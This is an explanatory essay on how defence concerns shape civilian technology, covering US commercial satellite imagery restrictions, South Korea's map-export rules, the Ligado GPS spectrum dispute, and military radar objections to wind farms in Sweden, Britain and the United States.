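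The rules probably delayed American companies by a few years in the race for one-metre images. The government had dropped the old ceiling in 1988 but did not say clearly what it would license until 1994. Lockheed received a licence that spring, and Ikonos reached orbit in September 1999, after an earlier launch had failed. Most of the five years in between went on building and financing the satellite, which would have taken several years under any rules. By 2014 the limit hardly restricted anyone. DigitalGlobe's newest satellite had a resolution of 31 centimetres, too coarse to break a 25-centimetre limit.

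The 2020 rule dropped the single number and sorted satellites into three tiers. The first covers systems whose images are substantially the same as what foreign companies already sell, and the government cannot order their operators to stop. The second covers systems that only other American companies can match, and their operators must obey temporary orders to limit what they collect or sell. The third covers capabilities that nobody else offers, and the government can add further conditions for a year, or up to three with extensions. The government's power over a satellite company therefore depends on foreign availability, which officials had kept out of the encryption rules.

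### Images of Israel

Congress had already applied a foreign availability test to images of Israel. The Kyl-Bingaman amendment, passed in 1996 as part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1997, allowed American companies to collect or sell these images only if they were no more detailed than those available from other commercial sources. The regulator set the limit at a resolution of two metres, at which a car takes up about two pixels, and applied it to the Palestinian territories and the Golan Heights too. American companies had to blur their images to that level before selling them, so Gaza looked much fuzzier in online maps than neighbouring countries did.

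Under the test, the limit should have loosened as foreign satellites improved, but someone first had to decide that they had improved. Airbus of France was selling images of Israel at about 50 centimetres from roughly 2012, while the American limit stayed at two metres. Michael Fradley and Andrea Zerbini, archaeologists at Oxford who used the images to monitor damage to ancient sites, published evidence of the foreign sales and argued that the limit no longer met the law's test. The regulator changed it to 40 centimetres in the summer of 2020. For about eight years, the restriction therefore protected very little and mainly affected people who used American images because they were cheap or free.

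### Shutter control

President Clinton's 1994 directive made *shutter control*, the government's power to interrupt a company's service, a condition of selling sharp images. If the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State found that national security or foreign policy was at risk, the Commerce Secretary could order a company to stop photographing an area or to withhold the pictures. Cabinet members who disagreed could appeal to the President.

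The government has never formally used shutter control, according to *Blind Spots* (2026), an investigation by the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR). Its legal position was part of the reason. News organisations had argued since the 1990s that shutter control was censorship before publication. CJR argues that it is largely safe from a free speech challenge, because the order goes to a satellite company that has accepted a licence and not to a news publisher. No court has ruled on the question, and the government had little reason to seek a ruling when other methods worked.

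In October 2001, as American aircraft began bombing Afghanistan, the Pentagon bought exclusive rights to all images of the country from Ikonos, the most detailed commercial imaging satellite available. The deal cost about $1.9 million for the first month, and the Pentagon let it lapse in December. It kept the images from other buyers without officials having to issue or justify an order, while the company got paid and the armed forces received extra pictures. But an exclusive purchase works only when there are few sellers. Today the Pentagon would have to buy exclusive rights from several American companies and persuade Airbus and a number of Chinese firms to sell as well.

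Another kind of purchase gave the US government lasting influence. From 2003 its official policy was to rely on commercial images as much as possible, and multi-year contracts made it the industry's most important customer. *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта* (Рудич, 2026), a Russian-language summary of a *New York Times* investigation, reports that US defence and intelligence agencies provide as much as 59 per cent of revenue at some operators. A company that depends so heavily on the government would be reluctant to refuse its requests, even those with no legal force.

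The government can also withhold images that it has already paid for. In March 2025, when President Trump paused military aid and intelligence for Ukraine, the United States suspended Ukrainian accounts on a government platform that distributed unclassified commercial images. The supplier, now called Vantor, had no say because the platform belonged to the government. Ukraine could still buy images elsewhere, but it had lost a free and convenient source. Access returned within days, after Ukraine agreed to a proposed ceasefire. According to CJR, companies such as Vantor then saw more interest from governments that wanted their own satellites.

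### The Iran war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran struck back at American bases in the Gulf. Commercial satellite images soon embarrassed Washington. On 2 March CNN used them to show a smoking operations centre in Kuwait where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members, before the Pentagon had given details of the attack. Other news organisations used them to show that the United States had probably carried out a strike on an Iranian elementary school that killed 175 people, a finding the Pentagon at first disputed.

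On 6 March, Planet began delaying new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by four days. Days later it extended the delay to two weeks and added all of Iran (Arana, 2026, *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*, AFP). The company said it had consulted experts inside and outside the government about how to stop adversaries from using the images to choose targets. On 4 April it told customers that it would indefinitely withhold images of the region taken from 9 March onward. According to *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026), the US government had asked all imagery providers to do so. Planet kept the right to release images case by case for urgent needs or in the public interest.

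Vantor told Reuters that the government had not contacted it. The company had its own long-standing policy of limiting who could order or buy pictures of places where American or allied forces were operating. Its statement is hard to reconcile with the claim that the government asked every provider. Officials may not have needed to ask Vantor, since its policy already produced the result they wanted.

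Images of some places far from Iran also disappeared from the market. Рудич lists Edwards Air Force Base in California, Djibouti, Cyprus, Crete and South Sudan. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) summarises an opinion article by the analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs, who found that the restrictions also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon.

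The companies relaxed the restrictions gradually. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in early July that Planet was restoring its Middle East images, about four months after the first delay. But American military operations against Iran resumed that month, and in November Planet's service was still only partly restored. *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*, a notice from the American reseller Apollo Mapping, told customers in October that the areas where the company could not deliver sharp images had shrunk significantly as tensions eased.

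Washington also made its request to the European Union, whose Copernicus programme publishes free satellite images, usually within hours. In July the EU announced a delay on images of the Gulf of Oman in response, according to Noovo Info's *L’UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026), which carried an AFP report. Two weeks later it declared the decision void without explaining why. In late October the investigative group Bellingcat found that since March, Copernicus had been publishing images of Gaza City, the Israeli coast and part of the West Bank more than 24 hours late. The European Commission then admitted to "restrictive measures" but would not say where they applied. The sharpest Copernicus images have a resolution of 10 metres, too coarse to show a car, but they easily show an aircraft carrier more than 300 metres long.

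### Did withholding the images work?

A short delay is reasonable because troops, ships and mobile air defences move, so a fresh picture is far more useful to an attacker than an old one. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, accepted this but told CJR that "a two-week delay solves the targeting problem". He suspected that the indefinite hold had more to do with embarrassing things the pictures had revealed. A longer hold could also serve a military purpose, because pictures taken after a strike show the attacker whether it needs to strike again, but this argument is weaker because Iran had pictures of its own.

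Iran published satellite images of more than a hundred strikes on American and allied sites. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes how the *Washington Post* located 128 of these images and checked 109 of them against Copernicus. The newspaper found damage to at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites, much more than the American government had acknowledged. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any American company, though outsiders would probably not see such evidence if it existed. But Iran had acquired a Chinese-built satellite in 2024, and several news organisations reported that it received images from China and targeting data from Russia. In May the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms for supplying Iran with satellite images.

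Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that after the American companies withdrew, competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered images of the same places. Journalists and aid workers turned to Airbus, to resellers in Germany, Australia and South Korea, and to Copernicus. They could still investigate a great deal, but more slowly and in less detail. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that the loss mattered most in the first one to three days after a strike, before anyone had established what had happened. The restrictions reduced public knowledge of the war, but it is doubtful that they reduced Iran's knowledge by nearly as much.

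The government might not have been able to order a blackout under the 2020 rule. Foreign companies sell sharper images than Planet does, but none matches its daily coverage, and it is unclear how officials would have weighed sharpness against daily coverage. By asking instead, the government avoided that question and the rule's requirement to restrict the smallest area for the shortest time. The Defense Department and the National Reconnaissance Office declined to answer questions about the requests, which are publicly known mainly because Planet told its customers. Nathaniel Raymond, who directs Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, called the limits "business as usual" and noted that Planet and Vantor's predecessor had also restricted images of Gaza in 2023.

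The House Intelligence Committee has since asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government. Ballinger and Toombs expect this to give officials more leverage. Customers abroad are looking for suppliers that Washington cannot influence. The United Arab Emirates has five radar satellites with a resolution of 25 centimetres, which work at night and through cloud. Kelevitch warns that such purchases often replace one dependency with another. A Finnish company helped to build the Emirati satellites, for example, and Finland is subject to EU export controls.

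### South Korea's maps

South Korea kept a civilian mapping service out for much longer, using a legal power that the US government does not have over satellite images. Korean law forbids anyone to send survey maps more detailed than 1:25,000 (one centimetre to 250 metres) abroad without government permission, and a panel that includes the defence ministry and the intelligence service considers each request. Google wanted to export maps at 1:5,000 (one centimetre to 50 metres) because coarser maps do not show alleys and building entrances well enough for walking directions.

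Google first asked to export detailed map data from South Korea in 2007, and the government refused. South Korea is still formally at war with North Korea, and officials argued that precise maps combined with Google's satellite images would help the North aim missiles and artillery at sensitive sites. When Google applied again in 2016, the government said it would agree if Google blurred military sites in its satellite images, as Korean map services do. Google declined, and the government refused again that November. Google already licensed the detailed map from a Korean company, but it could not process the data on its servers abroad. Its maps therefore lacked driving and walking directions, and the Korean companies Naver and Kakao took most of the market.

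The security argument was weaker than the long refusal suggests. Anyone could look up a Seoul street on Naver, and other companies sold unblurred satellite images of South Korea. The remaining risk was that one convenient service would combine accurate coordinates with clear pictures of bases. Other interests also favoured refusal. Approval would give Naver and Kakao a stronger competitor, and politicians wanted Google to build servers in South Korea, where the authorities could more easily tax and regulate it.

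Google applied for a third time to export map data from South Korea in February 2025. The South Korean government postponed its decision three times, and Google agreed to blur sensitive sites and hide the coordinates of places in the country. The US government, which had long listed the map rule as a trade barrier, was negotiating with Seoul over tariffs. In a joint statement that November, South Korea promised to make it easier to move location data across borders. On 27 February 2026 it approved the export on security conditions, including the blurring and the hidden coordinates.

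South Korea's refusals had delayed Google's full service by about 19 years. Google's own refusal to blur its images accounts for roughly half of that delay, since the final terms were close to those on offer in 2016. South Korea could hold out for so long partly because no foreign supplier had an equally good map. Satellites can photograph Seoul without permission, but surveying every alley takes people on the ground, and the South Korean government owned the best survey.

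## Radio spectrum: the LightSquared and Ligado network

The US Defense Department has no vote when a civilian company applies for radio frequencies, unlike South Korea's defence ministry, which could help stop Google from exporting detailed map data because it sat on the panel that gave permission. In 2020 the US regulator overruled the department's objection to a new mobile network planned by Ligado, formerly called LightSquared. The network never opened, and the company went bankrupt once before the decision and again after it.

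### Why a neighbouring signal can drown out GPS

Regulators divide the radio spectrum into bands and reserve each for particular uses. The main civilian GPS signal is centred on 1,575 MHz, in a band that runs from 1,559 to 1,610 MHz. The band just below it, starting at 1,525 MHz, was reserved for satellites that serve ships, vehicles and remote places. Both bands carried faint signals from space, so they could operate side by side.

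Towers on the ground upset this arrangement. The National Academies' *Analysis of Potential Interference Issues Related to FCC Order 20-48* (2023) explains that every transmitter leaks a little power into the next band, and every receiver picks up some power from outside its own. By 2009 the GPS industry and LightSquared's predecessor had settled the leakage issue. The later dispute was mostly about *overload*, in which a receiver picks up a strong signal that a neighbouring operator is entitled to send.

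LightSquared planned towers with an effective power of about 1,600 watts. By the standard formula for radio waves in open space, such a tower 100 metres away delivers roughly 300 billion times as much power to a receiver as a GPS satellite does from 20,000 kilometres. A good filter can block most of the tower's signal, but manufacturers had little reason to fit one while the neighbouring band was quiet.

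The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses civilian networks, is an independent agency with five commissioners. Defence objections reach it through the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which also assigns frequencies to federal users. The FCC does not have to follow NTIA's advice, though it has usually done so. NTIA's *Petition for Reconsideration or Clarification* (2020) lists several examples, including the FCC's 1997 decision to move a commercial data service to another band to protect military satellites, and a 1959 court ruling that upheld its refusal to give an electronics company frequencies that the government needed.

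### The 2011 approval and the tests

LightSquared began as a satellite phone company. In 2003 the FCC let such companies add ground stations to fill gaps in their coverage. The investment firm Harbinger Capital took over LightSquared in March 2010, planning to build a nationwide 4G network whose service other companies would sell to the public. The FCC made the plan a condition of the takeover and required the network to cover 100 million people by the end of 2012 and 260 million by the end of 2015.

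That November LightSquared asked for permission to serve phones that worked only with its towers, not its satellites. The GPS industry objected that the towers would overload its receivers. Genachowski (2012), then the FCC's chairman, told Congress that the industry had never raised this problem before that autumn, seven years after the FCC first allowed ground stations in the band. NTIA answered that nobody had expected a network like this one when the FCC wrote the earlier rules.

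FCC staff approved the request in January 2011 before anyone had studied the problem. But the FCC's *Order and Authorization* (2011) barred LightSquared from starting commercial service until a working group had studied it and the FCC was satisfied with the result. LightSquared accepted the condition, confident that it would not delay the network. The company had already spent $600 million on a new satellite and agreed to pay $337.5 million to Inmarsat, a British satellite operator that shared the band, to rearrange their scattered frequencies into larger blocks.

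LightSquared wanted two channels, and the upper one came within four megahertz of the GPS band. In the first tests, it disrupted every category of receiver. The company then offered to start with only the lower channel, from 1,526 to 1,536 MHz, and the government tested that in the autumn of 2011.

Engineers tested GPS receivers in an echo-free chamber at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. They played simulated GPS signals together with LightSquared's signal, which they produced using the company's own antenna and filters. They counted a receiver as harmed if its noise rose by one decibel, or about 26 per cent. *Follow-on Assessment of LightSquared Ancillary Terrestrial Component Effects on GPS Receivers* (2012), a report by NPEF, an engineering forum run jointly by the Defense and Transportation Departments, found that 69 of 92 general navigation receivers were harmed. The effect reached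 more than 100 metres from a simulated tower. At the highest power, some receivers lost GPS completely and others were barely affected.

LightSquared (2012) called the tests rigged and complained that some of the devices had been out of production for over a decade. The complaint about old devices was fair as it applied to the share of receivers harmed, but people still use old receivers. The engineers could not test better filters because none were available, and they estimated that upgrading military and aviation equipment would take at least 10 to 15 years.

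In January 2012 the heads of the federal committee for GPS told NTIA that there appeared to be "no practical solutions or mitigations" in the near future. NTIA reached the same conclusion and wrote to the FCC on 14 February. According to *Interference Studies Lead FCC to Block LightSquared Operations* (2012) on the official GPS website, the FCC immediately announced that it would keep the ban and proposed to withdraw its approval. Congress had already passed a funding law, quoted in an FCC notice, that barred the FCC from spending money on lifting the ban until it had resolved the concerns about GPS. LightSquared filed for bankruptcy that May.

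### The 2020 approval

The company emerged from bankruptcy in 2015, according to Inside Towers' *FCC Approves Ligado's 5G Network Over Protests* (2020), and returned with a smaller plan. It gave up the upper channel, which left a 23 MHz gap between its towers' signals and the GPS band, and it reached agreements with several GPS manufacturers. In 2018 it changed its plan again to protect aircraft, and the final limit on each tower was about 10 watts. The company now mainly wanted to connect industrial equipment and run private networks for companies.

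All five FCC commissioners voted for Ligado's plan in April 2020. Bloomberg Law's *Ligado Wins Approval for Airwaves Plan U.S. Military Opposes* (2020) reported that a few days earlier, the Defense and Transportation Departments had said they and nearly a dozen other agencies were "strongly opposed". But the administration was split, and the FCC's chairman cited support from the Secretary of State, according to Converge Digest's *FCC approves Ligado for low-power L-band terrestrial network* (2020).

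The FCC required Ligado to be able to switch off towers that caused trouble, to repair or replace affected government receivers, and to cooperate with any agency that expected interference. NTIA called these conditions impractical and asked the FCC to cancel the approval. The armed forces had about a million GPS receivers, many of them inside weapons, and the details were often classified. A soldier whose receiver failed would probably not know that a Ligado tower was the cause. In January 2021 the FCC refused to suspend its order, according to the legal site tlp.law.

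### How much interference counts as harm

The two sides disagreed more about what to measure than about physics. The Defense Department and NTIA wanted to keep the network from lowering any receiver's signal-to-noise ratio by more than 1 dB. Most receivers still work well after a 1 dB loss, but the threshold is meant as a safety margin for cases such as a receiver that already has a poor view of the sky. Engineers can also apply it without knowing what the receiver is for.

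The FCC preferred to judge harm by whether a receiver performed worse, for example by giving a less accurate position. Its rules define harmful interference with navigation as interference that endangers the service's functioning, and a 1 dB loss normally does not. NTIA replied that a protection threshold should prevent harm before it happens, and that the FCC's method was untested. A group of senators argued that the method would require endless case-by-case reviews. The choice of measure mattered because NTIA found that even the 10-watt plan would affect many receivers.

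Congress asked the National Academies to settle the matter, and in September 2022 their committee found that neither method worked well. The 1 dB test was more informative but stricter than most uses of GPS required. It could also reward poor design by protecting receivers that picked up signals outside their own band. Measuring position errors was too narrow, because people also use GPS for timing, surveying and other tasks. A newcomer could not use either method to work out in advance how much power it could safely use.

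Most ordinary receivers, including those in phones and certified aircraft equipment, would suffer no significant harm under the 2020 terms. High-precision receivers, which surveyors and farmers use, were the most vulnerable. The committee also found that every manufacturer could build receivers that withstand Ligado's signals. But military equipment has to pass long and expensive certification, so replacing it could take too long. Ligado's user devices would disrupt Iridium satellite phones up to 732 metres away.

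Both sides claimed that the report supported them, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022). The report suggests that the case against the network was much weaker in 2020 than in 2012, at least for ordinary civilian users. Outsiders cannot judge the military case, because the Defense Department gave the committee its conclusions without public data and the detailed discussion is in a classified annex.

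### An approval without a network

The Defense Department's objection had more effect after the FCC approved the network than before. Among other restrictions, the defence authorisation act that became law on 1 January 2021 barred the department from contracting with any company that ran a ground network on these frequencies, unless the Secretary of Defense certified that the network did not harm military GPS receivers. Mobile operators, the most obvious customers for Ligado's spectrum, also sell services to the Pentagon, so the act gave them a reason to avoid the network.

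The FCC's conditions also allowed agencies that opposed the network to delay it by not cooperating. Ligado could not start until it had coordinated with government agencies, but the order apparently did not oblige them to cooperate, and NTIA had insisted that the FCC had no authority to make them. In September 2022, days after the National Academies report, Ligado dropped a planned trial so that it could work with NTIA.

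Ligado sued the government for $40 billion in October 2023 (Wilson 2024, *Claims Court Won't Toss $40B Ligado Spectrum Takings Case*). It argued that the Defense Department had taken its property by using its licensed frequencies, and that the department and other agencies had also done so by refusing to cooperate. The trial judge let most of the claim proceed but rejected the part that challenged the 2021 act, because a licence gives its holder no property right against Congress.

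The government appealed on several points. In March 2026, three appeals judges ruled in *Ligado Networks LLC v. United States* (Taranto, 2026) that the court could hear the case. They sent back the main question, whether an FCC licence is property that other agencies can take, for more detailed argument. The judges noted that the order never promised Ligado exclusive use and that official tables list the frequencies as shared with the government. They also doubted that Ligado could have a firm right to start a service that depended on other agencies' voluntary cooperation. If Ligado loses, an agency could obstruct a licensed network without having to pay for it.

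In January 2025 Ligado filed for bankruptcy again, with more than $8 billion of debt. Its rescue plan was to let AST SpaceMobile, which connects ordinary phones by satellite, use the frequencies. This would return the band to its original purpose, satellite communication. Inmarsat, which Ligado still owed money under their old agreement, fought the plan until the companies settled that June.

The military objection was probably one of several causes. Ligado carried debts from its first attempt, and a network limited to 10-watt towers on a narrow channel would have been hard to sell anyway, especially to operators that had since bought other spectrum. But the low power and narrow channel were concessions to GPS users, and lenders also had to consider that the network's largest opponent could keep delaying it.

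### The 3 GHz band

The Defense Department was in a stronger position over the frequencies from 3.1 to 3.45 GHz, because its own radars already used them. Mobile operators wanted this band because it can carry a lot of data over useful distances. Their equipment could also work there with little change, since other countries use nearby frequencies for 5G. The department had already conceded the frequencies just above this band, from 3.45 to 3.55 GHz, which the FCC auctioned in 2021 and 2022 for more than $22 billion on terms that protected military users in some places.

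In the infrastructure act of November 2021, Congress funded a Defense Department study of whether the department could share the next part of the spectrum with commercial users. The department's report, finished in September 2023, concluded that sharing was feasible only under demanding conditions, including a system that would detect military radars and move commercial users out of their way almost instantly. Nobody had yet shown that such a system would work on the necessary scale. The radars include those that Navy destroyers use to track missiles, and the armed forces warned that moving them to other frequencies would be extremely expensive and take decades.

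The department thus assessed a proposal that it was also the main party opposing. It knew its radars best, but outsiders could not easily check its claims, just as they could not easily check the classified evidence on Ligado. The FCC's general authority to hold spectrum auctions lapsed in March 2023, partly because senators who supported the military's position in the dispute would not agree to an extension on the terms offered.

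Congress restored that authority in the tax and spending act of July 2025. The act ordered officials to find 800 MHz of spectrum for auction, but excluded the frequencies from 3.1 to 3.45 GHz and another military band from 7.4 to 8.4 GHz. The exclusion and the new auction authority both last until September 2034. Mobile operators cannot avoid the exclusion by turning to a foreign supplier, as buyers of encryption software or satellite images could, because anyone who wants to transmit in the United States needs American permission.

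## Wind farms and military radar

Congress kept mobile networks out of the 3.1 to 3.45 GHz band because their transmissions might disturb military radars. Armed forces in several countries object to wind turbines for a similar reason, since turbines are tall, reflect radio waves and have moving blades. Objections from Sweden's armed forces stopped 13 offshore wind farms in 2024. In the United States, security objections held up hundreds of projects in 2025 and 2026, although judges repeatedly ruled against the government.

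### How turbines confuse a radar

A radar sends out pulses of radio waves and times the echoes. It separates aircraft from hills and buildings using the Doppler effect, which raises the frequency of an echo from anything moving towards the radar. At a radar frequency of 3 GHz, the shift is 20 hertz for every metre per second of speed. Echoes from the ground have no shift, so a computer can filter them out.

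The tip of a large turbine blade moves at about 80 metres per second, or nearly 300 kilometres an hour. When it moves straight towards the radar, it shifts the frequency of the echo by about 1,600 hertz, and the parts of the blade nearer the hub produce every smaller shift. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour produces a shift of about 1,000 hertz, which is within that range. The radar may therefore show false aircraft above the wind farm, and a filter that removes them may remove the drone too.

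Turbines can also hide targets from radar. Many radars filter out any echo that is not clearly stronger than its surroundings, so a group of strong turbine echoes can make the radar miss a weak one nearby. Towers and blades also block part of the beam, leaving a shadow behind the wind farm.

This matters most for missiles that fly low over the sea, because the curve of the Earth hides them until they are close. By the standard formula, a radar 30 metres above the water first detects a missile flying at 30 metres when it is about 45 kilometres away. At 240 metres per second, a typical speed for a cruise missile, the missile arrives about three minutes later. The same radar can detect a turbine 300 metres tall from more than 90 kilometres away.

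### Mitigations, and a British test

Engineers can improve the radar's filters, replace the radar, or add a second one that covers the area from another angle. Developers can move turbines, build fewer of them, or agree to stop them when the military asks. Stopping the blades removes the Doppler problem but not the shadow, and it would help little in a surprise attack.

Britain tried one of these fixes on a working air defence radar. Offshore wind developers paid for a new Lockheed Martin radar at Trimingham, on the Norfolk coast, so that they could build wind farms within its range. The plan relied on a zone around the turbines in which the radar would not automatically start tracking new objects, but would keep following any it had already picked up outside it. This keeps turbines from showing up as aircraft, but the plan works only if the radar can still detect real aircraft inside the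 zone. In August 2018, after trials, the Ministry of Defence stopped accepting this approach for wind farms with more than one turbine because the turbines had affected the radar more than expected.

The ministry then paid companies to develop better filters and radar-absorbing blade materials rather than trying to stop offshore wind. The government kept approving wind farms, sometimes on condition that the ministry accept a radar solution before any turbines went up. The British trials show that the military problem is real and that a mitigation both sides have accepted on paper can fail.

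### Sweden's refusal

Sweden's defence minister, Pål Jonson, said in November 2024 that wind farms in the Baltic could cut the warning of a cruise missile attack from two minutes to one. At 240 metres per second, a missile would fly about 14 kilometres further before being detected. Outsiders cannot check the warning times because the range of Swedish radars is secret, but voters and developers could understand the specific harm he described. The refused sites were in the sea between Sweden and the Russian territory of Kaliningrad or further north along the Swedish coast.

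The Swedish Environmental Protection Agency's *Distribution of final decissions regarding 13 planned offshore windfarms in Swedish EEZ* (2024) summarised the government's brief legal reasoning in English for seven neighbouring countries. Swedish law protects areas that matter to defence "as far as possible" from projects that could seriously harm it. If an area is of national interest because of a defence installation, the law protects it without that qualification. Where national interests conflict, the government would normally favour the use that best serves the long-term management of land and water, but defence installations take precedence regardless of that test.

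The government considered the fossil-free electricity and the precautions the developers had offered, but still refused permission. Once it had accepted the armed forces' opinion about the area, the amount of electricity could hardly change the result. It did not go on to consider the cable permits.

The 13 projects had a planned capacity of about 30 gigawatts (GW), more than half the capacity of all Sweden's existing power stations. But developers would probably not have built all of them. Two months earlier the state-owned company Vattenfall had shelved Kriegers Flak, a Baltic wind farm that already had its permit, because the company would have had to pay for the grid connection itself. On the day of the refusals the government approved one project, Poseidon, off the west coast, which faces Denmark and Norway.

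Finland has a long border with Russia, yet its defence forces approved a large wind farm north of Åland, the Finnish islands between Finland and Sweden. But they have objected to many projects in eastern Finland, which is one reason most Finnish turbines are in the west. Estonia's defence ministry restricted the height of turbines over much of the country, and the state then bought more radars so that it could relax the limits. All three countries worry about Russian missiles and aircraft. Sweden was the strictest, perhaps because so many of its planned wind farms were on the side an attack would come from.

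### Five American offshore projects

In the United States, the government objected after it had issued the permits. On 22 December 2025 the Interior Department, which leases the seabed, suspended work on five offshore wind farms along the east coast for 90 days. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum cited classified Defense Department reports about risks to national security. The five had a combined capacity of nearly 6 GW, and one, Vineyard Wind, was already supplying electricity.

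The developers sued, and by early February 2026 four federal judges had let work resume on all five projects while the lawsuits continued. Kirk Lippold, a retired commander of the destroyer USS *Cole*, disputed the security argument, pointing out that the Defense Department had taken part in the reviews that led to the permits. The Interior Department had stopped construction at Vineyard Wind while letting the finished turbines run. One judge could not see the logic of that, since the supposed danger came from operating turbines.

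The government kept trying to stop offshore wind. It bought back some leases (McDermott, 2026, *Trump cites national security to stop offshore wind development*). In October 2026, it asked courts to send back the permits of three projects so that it could reconsider them (Gallucci, 2026, *Trump admin finds yet another way to attack offshore wind*). They included Revolution Wind, one of the five, which was by then generating power. For another, New England Wind, the government argued that Interior had not properly explained how the project complied with the law on offshore leases.

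### The Pentagon's review of onshore wind

Most American turbines stand on private land, where the military's power over them comes from aviation law. Anyone who wants to build something taller than 200 feet (61 metres) must notify the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which studies whether it would endanger aircraft. The FAA cannot finish its study until the Defense Department has given an opinion on national security. Neither agency has the authority to forbid a turbine, but insurers, lenders and local authorities often refuse to proceed without the FAA's finding of "no hazard". A late opinion from the Defense Department can therefore stop a wind farm without a formal refusal.

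In 2011 Congress set rules for the Pentagon's part in reviewing wind farms, which Karin Immergut, a federal judge in Oregon, described in *Renewable Northwest v. Hegseth* (2026). The Pentagon's Siting Clearinghouse first checks the project. The law allows 75 days for this, but the Pentagon's own regulation allows only 30. If the Clearinghouse finds no significant effect on the military, it tells the FAA and its review ends. Otherwise it sends the developer a notice of presumed risk, and a team of officials discusses possible mitigations with the developer. The talks may last at most 90 days unless both sides agree in writing to extend them. If they reach an agreement, the developer signs it, the Pentagon countersigns, and the FAA can finish its study.

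To object to a project outright, the Pentagon must find an "unacceptable risk to the national security of the United States". Under the legal definition, the Secretary of Defense must be able to demonstrate that the structure would endanger flights connected with the department's activities, interfere with efficient use of the airspace for those activities, or "significantly impair or degrade" the military's ability to train, test, operate or stay ready. Sweden's rule is easier for its armed forces to satisfy, because they do not have to prove a particular degree of harm once defence needs the area.

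The Pentagon often missed its deadlines. The government told the court that the whole process took an average of 491 days between 2012 and 2025, but also that one part of it, from forming the team to drafting an agreement, averaged 512 days. The two averages presumably cover different projects. The clearinghouse's first director, who gave evidence for the developers, estimated nine to 14 months from the notice of presumed risk to the final signature. Developers tolerated the delays because the reviews were predictable and usually ended in an agreement.

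### The freeze

The Pentagon shut down its process for agreements with wind developers in stages, starting with the final step. It signed its last agreement on 18 August 2025. In December it stopped sending out draft agreements, even where its own team had settled the terms, and in April 2026 it cancelled the remaining talks. In a memo of 7 May, it announced a reassessment of projects "causing impactful doppler interference", a description that fits only wind turbines, and promised to keep processing other energy projects promptly. It cited adversaries' growing abilities but did not specify them.

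The industry's estimates of the damage grew quickly. Axios' *Wind projects pile up as Pentagon reviews stall* (2026) reported in March that the freeze affected at least 30 wind farms totalling about 7.5 GW. The American Clean Power Association, a trade group, later told Canary Media that the freeze threatened more than 250 projects and 30 GW. McDermott's *Pentagon reviews are blocking wind farms, putting jobs at risk, lawsuit says* (2026) put the affected investment at $47 billion in 21 states. Members of Congress complained to the Defense Secretary of a "de facto moratorium" in *Delays in Completing and Transmitting Mitigation Agreements for Wind Energy Project Construction* (2026).

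Nine trade and environmental groups sued on 31 May, and 20 developers joined them. Dale Marks, the assistant secretary in charge of the clearinghouse, then gave the court a fuller explanation of the Pentagon's position. He said that drone warfare had changed dramatically within two years, and that the wars in Ukraine and Iran had shown that drones costing a few hundred dollars could destroy a $300 million bomber far from the front. Drones return much weaker radar echoes than turbines do, so a drone might cross a wind farm undetected. Marks said the Pentagon wanted to review its methods before it signed more agreements.

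This was a reasonable technical argument, and Immergut did not reject it. On 6 August 2026 she ruled that even a well-founded freeze was probably unlawful, because Congress had set deadlines and the Pentagon had missed them. The government pointed out that mitigation talks had almost always overrun the 90-day limit. She answered that past violations did not excuse new ones, and noted that the old delays had at least ended. Her order applied nationwide, but she saw little risk to national security in it, since the Pentagon could still object to any wind farm that met the legal test. Patteson (2026) reported in *Trump-nominated judge orders Pentagon to end halt on wind projects* that President Trump had nominated her.

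### The dispute over compliance

A government lawyer told the court in late September that reviews had restarted, but gave no examples of projects that had advanced. In October the plaintiffs asked Immergut to enforce her order. According to Raw Story's *Pentagon accused of sneaky dodge around judge's order to restart wind projects* (2026), they said the Pentagon had signed none of the agreements its teams had already negotiated and had written a new 119-page agreement to replace a version of about 20 pages. The new terms included vetting of staff and suppliers, which the plaintiffs said had nothing to do with radar or drones. Developers also objected that the Pentagon could withdraw its approval at its discretion, which would make a project hard to finance or insure.

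The Pentagon gave its first approvals on 22 October, to projects in Maine and South Dakota. According to a Bloomberg report carried in WindAction's *Pentagon clears wind farms in permitting reform push*, this was part of a bargain with senators over a bill to speed up energy permits. The administration had offered to release some 30 of about 300 stalled wind projects. In November Marks told the court that about 400 projects were waiting and that the Pentagon had too few staff to review them, according to DiGangi (2026), in *Around 400 onshore wind projects await DOD action, official tells court*. The staff shortage may explain why the backlog cleared slowly but not how it began, because Marks had earlier described the halt as a deliberate decision.

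Trump signed the permitting bill on 3 December. The next day the Pentagon told the court that it had endorsed about 33 agreements and cleared another 77 projects that would not affect its operations (Reuters, *Pentagon moves forward on 33 wind farm agreements it had held up*, 2026). All of them went on to the FAA. In November, Marks had counted nearly 300 projects still waiting.

### Was security a pretext?

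Many critics think the security claims are a pretext. *Trump promised to undo Biden's energy agenda. Instead, he changed who benefits* (2026), an opinion article in the libertarian magazine Reason, called them "bogus". Trump has often called turbines ugly, and he stopped new offshore permits soon after taking office, months before the classified reports appeared. In the Oregon case, the plaintiffs argued that hostility to wind power was the true reason for the freeze. The government replied that the freeze had a legitimate security basis whatever the President had said. Judge Immergut did not need to decide the question and left it open.

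Burgum and Marks both maintained that the danger was real, and the physics partly supports them. Sweden's armed forces worry about the same effect, it appeared in the British trials, and cheap long-range drones make it more serious than it was when the Pentagon signed its earlier agreements. Reopening some of those agreements would be sensible.

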